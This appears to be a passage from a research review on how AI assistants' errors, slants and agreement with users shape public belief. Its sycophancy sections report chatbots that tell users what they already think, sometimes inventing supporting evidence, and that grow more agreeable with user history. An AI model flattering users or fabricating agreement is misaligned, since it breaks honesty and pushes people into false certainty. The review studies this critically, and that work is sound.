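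Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the dialogues work in *Just the Facts* by removing possible causes one at a time. The standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. The drop was only 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned argument, and 11.6 when they told it to inform people and not to persuade them. Neither halving the length of the replies nor warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made a detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about half the full effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. It also seems to matter little whether people think they are talking to an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions when people thought they were talking to a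 human expert, as reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

If evidence is the main reason people change their minds, an ordinary factual answer might also correct false beliefs, even when nobody has told the assistant to persuade anyone. The same finding is also a reason to worry about errors, because specific facts change people's minds and a wrong figure looks just as specific as a right one.

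*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could protect people from false claims by prebunking, which means refuting a claim before people encounter it. In the days before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either talked to a chatbot or read an article, both of which drew on text written by GPT-4o. For some voters the material rebutted rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls, and for the others it covered a neutral topic. Everyone then read real published articles that spread the rumours, and rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with them.

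Voters who had seen the rebuttals agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the others. About a week later, after the election, 4,385 voters answered again, and the gap was 0.20 points. The rebuttals also reduced belief in rumours they hadn't covered, by nearly half a point in both surveys. Trust in the national count rose slightly at first, but by the second survey the researchers could no longer distinguish the difference from zero. The effects on rumours are small next to the starting average of 4.7, but voters also had the election itself to react to. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only a tenth of participants read one, so the comparison is rough.

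### Why people may be hard to mislead

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, offers a more general reason to doubt that people believe whatever an assistant tells them. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues from evolution that communication could have lasted only if listeners benefited from it on average. If they believed everything they heard, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listeners would eventually do better by ignoring speech altogether.

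Mercier's explanation is that people practise "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already believe, and if the two conflict, they look for a good argument or for signs that the speaker knows better and means well. If they find neither, they tend to keep their own view. He thinks this is why propaganda and advertising change fewer minds than most people suppose. He also thinks many false beliefs have little influence on what people do. For instance, most people who accepted the rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring did nothing about it.

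The conspiracy dialogues fit part of this account, since people yielded to evidence and mostly resisted persuasion without it. They fit less well with another part, the view that conspiracy beliefs are social commitments more than attempts to get at the truth, because such beliefs shouldn't give way so readily to facts. Costello and colleagues cite Mercier among the writers who hold this view.

Vigilance also depends on having some way to judge a claim. A tourist who reads that the Marley museum opened in 1987 has no earlier belief for the date to contradict, and nobody expects an argument for a date. The tourist can judge only the source, which has usually been right and has no obvious motive to lie. Mercier could reply that a wrong museum date does no harm, and that people look harder when something is at stake. But the gardener had money and three years of growth at stake, and still had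 no reason to suspect the figure of 90 centimetres. Mercier's argument is strongest for claims that clash with what a person already thinks, which low-salience errors seldom do.

### Systems set up to correct

The main objection to this view is that studies of corrective dialogue use systems that researchers have set up to correct people, and so can't show what ordinary errors do. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" each participant, and gave it that person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Even the version meant only to inform supplied counterarguments to a belief the researchers knew to be doubtful. Linegar and colleagues had their chatbot follow a script, and supplied it with rebuttals and official facts about election security. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in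 the conspiracy study true, 0.8% misleading and none false. An experiment with a system that tells people almost nothing untrue reveals little about an assistant that gets one answer in eleven wrong.

Defenders can reply that the chatbots in the comparison by Luettgau and colleagues ran with standard settings and made their usual errors, yet their users learned as much as people who searched. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to how far people moved towards the truth. NPR and NewsGuard also tested ordinary chatbots. Error rates have been falling, so older experiments may understate how well people would do with current systems.

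This reply is sound but limited. Luettgau and colleagues wrote their test statements in advance, about political issues that journalists and fact-checkers have covered heavily. If a chatbot gave someone a wrong detail that those statements didn't cover, the score would not have shown it. Participants were also doing research for a study, in one short session, whereas someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps is usually busy cooking. Longer studies are rare, though one followed people for a month as they judged news with an AI's help.

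For dates, doses and hedge spacings, then, the view depends mainly on the comparison in the table. It holds only if the old source was wrong more often than the assistant is and people weren't catching most of the old source's mistakes. Both conditions seem likely for someone who used to guess or trust the first search result, but are much less likely for someone who used to ask a pharmacist or read the label on the plant.

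## The view that errors shared by many people matter most

People who worry most about shared errors argue that scattered mistakes largely cancel out, but that errors which lean one way or reach everyone in the same form don't. They have in mind cases like the gardener with the thin hedge. The gardener's one good chance of learning what went wrong was to compare notes with a neighbour who had planted the same species 45 centimetres apart and grown a thick hedge. But if the neighbour asked the same assistant and also planted at 90, both hedges are thin, and each makes the other look normal.

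Errors can lean in one direction without being shared by many people, and vice versa. An assistant with only one user could nudge that user's opinion of strikes the same way in answer after answer. The wrong date for the Marley museum doesn't push opinion either way, and on this view it matters only if many people receive it.

### When a lean overtakes the noise

Suppose each answer on a subject moves a person's belief by b on average, plus a random amount that is as likely to push one way as the other and has a standard deviation (a typical size) of s. After n answers, the average parts add up to n·b. The random parts partly cancel, so their typical total is only s·√n. The lean therefore overtakes the noise once

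n > (s/b)²

With s = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the random part of each answer is ten times the size of the lean, so nobody could detect the lean by reading one answer. But after 100 answers, the accumulated lean is as large as the typical accumulated random error.

| Answers on the subject | Total lean | Typical noise | Chance that the belief has moved the way the answers lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 54% |
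| 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | 98% |

As one person reads more answers, the noise grows too, so scattered errors don't return that person to where they started. Those errors cancel mostly across people. If a thousand people each read one answer and their random shifts are independent, the noise in their average belief is about 0.003, while the lean is still 0.01. A lean that takes 100 answers to become noticeable in one person can therefore show up in a large population almost at once.

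The calculation assumes that all the answers bear on the same belief, that the hundredth moves it as much as the first, and that these shifts don't fade. Someone who asks twenty questions a day on many subjects might need years to get 100 answers about labour history. Fading matters even more. If the belief loses a fraction f of its total shift between one answer and the next, the lean stops growing at b/f and the noise at about s/√(2f). With the values above, the lean then overtakes the noise only if f is below about 2%. For someone who asks about the subject once a day, the shift would need a half-life of at least 35 days.

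### Slanted summaries

The best evidence that ordinary AI answers are slanted, and that the slant influences readers' opinions, comes from an experiment on 1,912 people in the United States. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave participants summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or one of three GPT-4o summaries: the default, one with a liberal framing or one with a conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

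The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the default AI summary, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. It was 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one. GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to a range of similar events, which matters because a slant adds up only if it recurs. But the effect of the default summary is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant difference from Wikipedia in any group. These tests were weaker because the groups were smaller, but a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group.

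This finding is relevant to belief drift because fact-checking would not have caught the lean, though it isn't strictly drift, since the summaries were accurate and an opinion about strikes isn't false. The experiment also measured the lean relative to Wikipedia, which may have its own. Karell told PsyPost in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that the team had picked unfamiliar events and would probably have found no effect with the September 11 attacks. He called the effects modest and thought they might accumulate over many uses, but said this needed more research. Each participant read only two summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the effects accumulate.

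In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), participants who used models with a partisan bias moved towards that bias even when it opposed their own party. The researchers deliberately chose biased models, so the experiment shows how people respond to a strong lean but gives little evidence of how strongly ordinary models lean.

A study of shopping found a much larger effect. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. But the researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive, so the test shows the effect of a large distortion, which most summaries don't contain. The published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive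 Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 26% of summaries changed the tone at all.

An earlier version of that paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports the direction of the changes. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarised Amazon reviews, 7.9% of its summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative. Two small Llama models were also roughly balanced, while Microsoft's Phi-3-mini made reviews more negative more than twice as often as it made them more positive. The most common single change was from positive to neutral. These models are old, but GPT-3.5-turbo's results show that errors can be frequent and still have almost no lean. Summaries like these would often mislead a shopper about a particular headset, but over many purchases they would hardly push that shopper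 towards buying more.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

An assistant can also lean towards whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this, without human participants, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and initially gives it a 50% chance. In each round the user states an opinion, more likely the one they currently favour. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. The user treats the reply as honest evidence and updates their belief by Bayes' rule,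 the standard formula for revising a probability.

Each reply multiplies the user's odds for the opinion it supports by 1.5. One agreeing reply takes the user from 50% to 60% sure and a second takes them to 69%, and each makes them more likely to state the same opinion again. Once the replies for one side outnumber those for the other by twelve, the user is more than 99% sure. If the belief is false, the researchers count this as a catastrophic spiral. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled within 100 rounds and the rest became convinced of the truth. The outcome depended on which opinion they voiced first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

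The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random. This caused spirals too, but fewer of them at every rate tested. From the margin of twelve, one can calculate that about 23% of users will become sure of the falsehood at some point in 100 rounds if every reply is random, compared with 50% if every reply flatters. Noise can therefore mislead people who treat each reply as evidence, but a lean misleads more than twice as many in this case.

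Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users also helped. Warned users recognized a chatbot that flattered them most of the time, but one that did so in up to half of its replies still misled some of them. They were more vulnerable to selected truths than to false statements, probably because selection is harder to detect. However, the simulated user has no other source of information and discusses one question for 100 rounds, which few people do for a detail such as a museum date.

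Real chatbots can become more agreeable as they learn about a user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversation history or a short profile based on it, and asked them for personal advice. With the profile, agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the history was synthetic and unrelated to the student.

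The study described in Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* compared models' answers with and without the accumulated material. It did not follow the models from day to day, although the headline suggests a gradual change. The study involved real students, but the researchers measured the models' answers, not what the students came to believe.

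Agreeable chatbots also don't fit the argument about shared errors well, because they push different people in different directions. When every reply in the simulation was sycophantic, users split evenly between truth and falsehood, so their average belief stayed at about 50% even though almost all of them had moved away from it. Errors of this kind make people more certain and push their beliefs further apart, rather than giving a population one shared false belief.

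### When a group relies on one source

Francis Galton and later writers on the "wisdom of crowds" observed that the average of many people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates. Spiro (2026) explains in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that this depends on people making independent errors, which then cancel out.

Suppose 11 people settle questions by majority vote, and each is wrong 9% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about one question in 6,000. If all 11 instead ask one assistant that is wrong 9% of the time, and accept its answers, the majority is wrong on 9% of questions. Each person is as accurate as before, so a study that tested them one at a time would find no harm, even though the group makes more than 500 times as many mistakes.

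| How the 11 people get their answers | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| All separately | 1 question in 6,000 |
| Three share an assistant, eight answer separately | 1 in 380 |
| Groups of four, four and three use three independent assistants | 1 in 44 |
| Five share an assistant, six answer separately | 1 in 26 |
| Six or more share an assistant | 1 in 11 |

The group loses most of its protection against error before a majority of its members share a source. If five people rely on the assistant and it is wrong, one mistake by anyone else makes the group's vote wrong.

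These figures assume that each question has two possible answers, that nobody discusses or checks anything, and that votes count equally. With more than two possible answers, people who erred independently would seldom settle on the same wrong one, so the contrast would be larger. The most important assumption is that people alone are as accurate as the assistant. If each person would be wrong 40% of the time without it, their majority would be wrong on about 25% of questions, compared with 9% if they all shared the assistant. Sharing it makes the group more accurate when the individual error rate is above about 31%. Sharing one source therefore does the most harm on subjects that people already know fairly well, and it can help both the group and its members on subjects where they would otherwise be guessing.

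Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem formally in 2021, under the name "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than if each had relied on its own noisier judgement.

### Whether different assistants make different mistakes

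A group could regain some independence by using several assistants, provided that their errors differ. Spiro put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent sources:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

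The correlation probably overstates how much the three assistants have in common, though taken at face value it means that averaging their forecasts is little better than asking one. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both sensibly gave a coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors without sharing any bias.

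Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made the models. If that continues, better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain will be harder to catch by asking a second assistant.

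*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether such results show models agreeing "too much" depends on the baseline, because many models will get a hard question wrong even if they have nothing else in common. But a person who gets the same wrong date from two assistants will feel reassured whether the cause is shared training text or a hard question. Still, two wrong assistants contradicted each other about 40% of the time on the four-option questions, and a wrong assistant always contradicts a right one, so asking a second assistant would expose many errors if people did it.

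Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, and 179 of its questions were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but both were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

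Another of Spiro's results suggests that people's errors may have influenced the models' errors, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT existed, the forecasters' errors already followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors do. The comparison is weak because it covers only five topics, but the models could plausibly have learned the pattern from human writing. If so, assistants are repeating mistakes that many people already shared, and people's errors were already cancelling out poorly before assistants existed.

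### Errors that return as sources

A wrong answer can outlast the conversation if someone publishes it. Wikipedia provides a precedent from before chatbots. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited its article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also called the Brazilian aardvark. He had invented the name as a joke. British newspapers picked it up, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as evidence. By the time The New Yorker told the story in 2014, a careful reader who checked the name would have found several publications that seemed to confirm it independently, though all of them traced back to Breves's edit.

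With AI, such loops could take less effort. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates an AI system that searches the web and retrieves its own earlier writing, and finds that its answers become narrower. The paper also describes a loop that runs through people. A journalist writing about the best films of all time asks ChatGPT for a list and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't flag the article because a person wrote it, even though the list came from ChatGPT. Writers who rely on Google's top results already do something similar, with more effort.

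Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested the process directly in a simulation with AI writers and no human readers. Pairs of AI writers produced short articles over five rounds about facts such as where NASA held a 2015 briefing on Mars. The briefing was in Washington, but most of the writers' source material placed it in Houston. From the third round, some writers received the previous round's articles among their sources, while others received outside accounts instead.

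In the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles had been fed back to the writers, compared with 85 of 96 when they hadn't. That is an increase of 7.3 percentage points (interval about 2 to 13.5). Fewer articles endorsed the claim (14 against 22), though that difference could easily be due to chance. A typical article reported that most posts placed the briefing in Houston while others said Washington. This wording sounds cautious but still passes the wrong city on to the next writer.

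The baseline of 85 matters more than the increase. Of the twelve items each writer received, at least six gave the false account and only two were certain to give the correct one, so the error was already nearly everywhere. Removing the false detail from the returned articles also made little difference on the twelve main facts, because writers could find it in their other sources. The simulation shows that recirculation can make a dominant error somewhat more common. Most low-salience errors start as one wrong answer among many correct sources, and Liu's design can't show whether those would spread or die out.

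### Models of knowledge collapse

Some researchers expect a slower kind of harm, which they call knowledge collapse, in which public knowledge shrinks because so many people depend on the same systems. Their main evidence is mathematical models, which use equations for how people would behave rather than observations of people. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes two of them. Peterson used the first, in 2024, to argue that reliance on AI narrows what the public knows. In the second, published in 2026, people choose between making an effort and using an AI system whose benefit declines with use, and they can end up worse off than before AI existed.

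In the most discussed version of this view, people's general knowledge declines even though the AI's answers are not wrong in the ordinary sense. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and that people who work something out for themselves gain both. A gardener who reads up on hedges learns about roots and soil as well as spacing, and may tell the neighbours, while one who asks an assistant what to plant gets good advice for that garden but no general knowledge to pass on. As more people rely on assistants, the stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes learning for oneself less rewarding, so people learn even less. In the model, if people's effort to learn responds strongly enough to these rewards and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls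 to zero.

In this model, greater accuracy makes collapse more likely, so falling error rates would not be reassuring. One proposed remedy is to make AI advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers that remedy mostly infeasible, and objects that the model's result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. They do cite studies in which activity fell on the programming site Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well. Those studies observed real behaviour, but a person who posts less hasn't necessarily learned less, and society doesn't necessarily know less.

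A model by a partly overlapping team is closer to the question of shared errors. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with people who each have one noisy piece of evidence and who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their friends. They then add an AI system that learns from everybody's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer:

next belief = (1 − β) × friends' average + β × AI's answer

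next AI answer = ρ × last AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. The AI adds no false information, but it can still mislead people by giving some of them too much weight. Members of a large, close-knit group have already reinforced one another's views, and an AI that learns from those views and repeats them to everyone counts them again. The researchers compare where beliefs settle with the plain average of all the original evidence. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of weightings reliably improves on having no AI across the societies they consider. If it updates more slowly, some weightings do. Separate systems for separate topics or communities always help, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

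People in the model receive no new evidence after the start, so nobody can discover a mistake by looking at the world. This assumption fits questions that events rarely test, such as museum dates, better than questions about warning lights. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone corrects the AI.

### Correcting an error for everyone at once

Defenders of shared systems can argue that a shared error is easier to correct. If a thousand people each have a different wrong idea about when the Marley museum opened, someone has to correct each of them. If they all got 1987 from Google, Google can change that one answer to 1986, and everyone who asks afterwards will get the correct year.

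Shared errors are also more likely to come to light. Suppose each person who receives a wrong answer has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. If the same error reaches a thousand people, the chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99.99%. This calculation assumes that people notice errors independently, which is again doubtful because almost everyone who asks about the museum lacks the same piece of knowledge. However, one person who works there would be enough to bring the error to light.

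A correction to the system doesn't reach people who already believe the error unless they ask again, and it doesn't reach articles that have copied the answer. In the stock-and-flow model, the correction stops the inflow of that one false belief, but the existing stock declines only as fast as people forget it or learn better elsewhere. If the name "Brazilian aardvark" had come from an assistant, its developer could have fixed the assistant quickly, but the newspapers that printed the name would not have changed.

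Users of one assistant don't always receive the same answer, either. Google's AI Overviews can give a right and a wrong answer to the same query within seconds, and a chatbot with a memory adapts what it writes to each user. This variation makes the group of 11 less likely to be wrong together. It also makes errors harder to fix, because an engineer investigating a complaint may enter the same question and get the right date.

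## How often assistants are wrong in ordinary use

The 9% error rate in the stock-and-flow model comes from one test of one Google product. Other recent tests of AI assistants produced rates from under 1% to nearly 50%. Some assistants are more accurate than others, but much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

### Google's AI Overviews

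Oumi ran its test at the request of The New York Times. In October 2025 and again in February 2026, it asked Google 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test models. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Times reported that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

Oumi also checked whether the pages Google linked to fully supported its correct answers. They didn't for 37% of those answers in October and 56% in February. That means the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 54% to 40%. The system's answers had become harder to check even though more of them were correct. When it gave 1987 for the Marley museum, it linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both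 1986 and 1987.

An answer can be wrong even when it links to a good source. Google's system was asked when the Classical Music Hall of Fame inducted the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. It linked to the hall's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The system can also repeat false claims from a web page. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a joke post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and a day later Google repeated that ranking.

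Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is stronger because, according to The Decoder, OpenAI built the test from questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the error rate should be higher than on ordinary questions. But OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access, and AI Overviews can look things up. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time when it worked alone.

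Oumi's grader was also an AI system, because checking thousands of answers by hand would take too long. If that grader misjudged 3% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones, a true error rate of 6.4% would be measured as 9%.

Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour deserves less confidence than the 9% error rate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and 9% of that is about 51 million an hour. But that figure holds only if every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

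### Wrong answers and wrong claims

OpenAI tests its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, which avoids Google's second objection. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the safety documents that the company publishes with its models, explains the method. An AI grader with web access looks for factual errors, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives both rates for four models:

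| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These averages imply that a typical o3 answer contained nearly nine claims, of which about one was wrong. If the wrong claims had been spread randomly across answers, about 70% of answers would have contained at least one. OpenAI found a major error in only 22%. Either the wrong claims were concentrated in a few answers, or many were too minor to count as major errors. The second possibility matters for belief drift, because a grader might class a slightly wrong museum date in a long answer about visiting Kingston as minor, and the per-answer rate would then leave it out.

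Later error rates per claim are lower but hard to compare with the August figures. Aigazine, a news site, reports that the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers. On the same test, the older GPT-5 Thinking scored 1.1% and 7.3%, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the August chart. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error, since the same model's error rate fell by about three quarters per claim but rose by about half per answer. The two sets of figures therefore don't form a trend. Rates this low also depend heavily on the grader. If it wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, those mistakes alone would exceed the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

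Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to OpenAI's May 2026 announcement, the new default model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Without the starting rates, these percentages can't show how often ChatGPT is wrong.

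Error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that testers should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a score that counts only right answers rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, one small OpenAI model abstained 52% of the time and another 1%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that on a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of questions and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. It was therefore wrong on about 27% of the questions it did answer.

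A newer model can give more wrong answers than its predecessor without knowing less. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that, on factual questions without web access, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Difficult questions and typical ones

Adversarial testing, in which researchers choose questions likely to make an assistant fail, is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often they affect people. In one experiment from a UNESCO and University College London report, researchers kept disagreeing with chatbots that had answered climate questions correctly. All fifteen models eventually accepted something false, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), but few people argue with a correct answer that persistently.

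Even within one adversarial test, the failure rate depends on how failure is defined. When NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about foreign propaganda, the chatbots left the falsehood wholly unchallenged in 7% of answers and correctly debunked it in about three-quarters. Counting every answer that didn't correctly debunk the falsehood as a failure would put the rate near 25%.

Questions about how to vote are closer to ordinary use. Shortly before the US midterm elections, NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results from October. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or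 inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the five other than Claude and Copilot averaged about 8%. Anthropic replied that IFPG had run part of the study through the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said that its own comparison had found similar answers on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to a separate test, in which NPR reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, saying it was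 unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT. That is a reasonable objection to an adversarial test, but it doesn't apply to the 13.9% average.

Several other groups tested chatbots on the same elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted incomplete answers as well as wrong ones in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. States United's *AI and Elections* repeated an earlier test, and CyberScoop reports that both models' error rates had dropped to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The Stochastic Parrot's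 *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, adds IFPG's rate for all its voter questions, including those that weren't about logistics.

| Test, all from 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, three states | Factual error | 0% |
| IFPG, all voter questions | Error | 5.1% |
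| IFPG, voting logistics | Error able to mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD, general voting questions | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD, general voting questions | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Voter guides, worst rate | Basic information wrong | 48% |

An average of the last column would not be meaningful because the rows cover different questions, months and chatbots, and some rows are subsets of others. A voter guide also contains many claims, so it has more opportunities for error than an answer about one deadline.

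To estimate the error rate a typical person encounters, researchers would have to weight each kind of question by how often people ask it. Suppose one question in twenty is as hard as those in Oumi's test, with a 9% error rate, and assistants get 1% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate would be 1.4%. If half the questions were that hard, it would be 5%. OpenAI's tests come closest to this weighting, but the company chooses the prompts and grades its own models.

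### Asking the same question again

An AI assistant can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, even when the facts haven't changed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and it published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented an old figure or policy as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent. The study covered too few questions to show how often people get a wrong answer.

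In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on a larger scale, using 544 prompts that are easy for most people, such as counting the steamless coffee mugs in a picture. The researchers, all at Google, started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and grouped them with close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

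If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row will all be right 89% of the time, which accounts for most of the fall from 97% to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is weak evidence about errors in dates, doses or hedge spacings.

Some errors are much more stable. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked 12 models 226 questions about satellite images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. Those 20 questions accounted for 60 of its 76 wrong answers. Across the six leading models, questions a model always got wrong accounted for between about half and 85% of its wrong answers.

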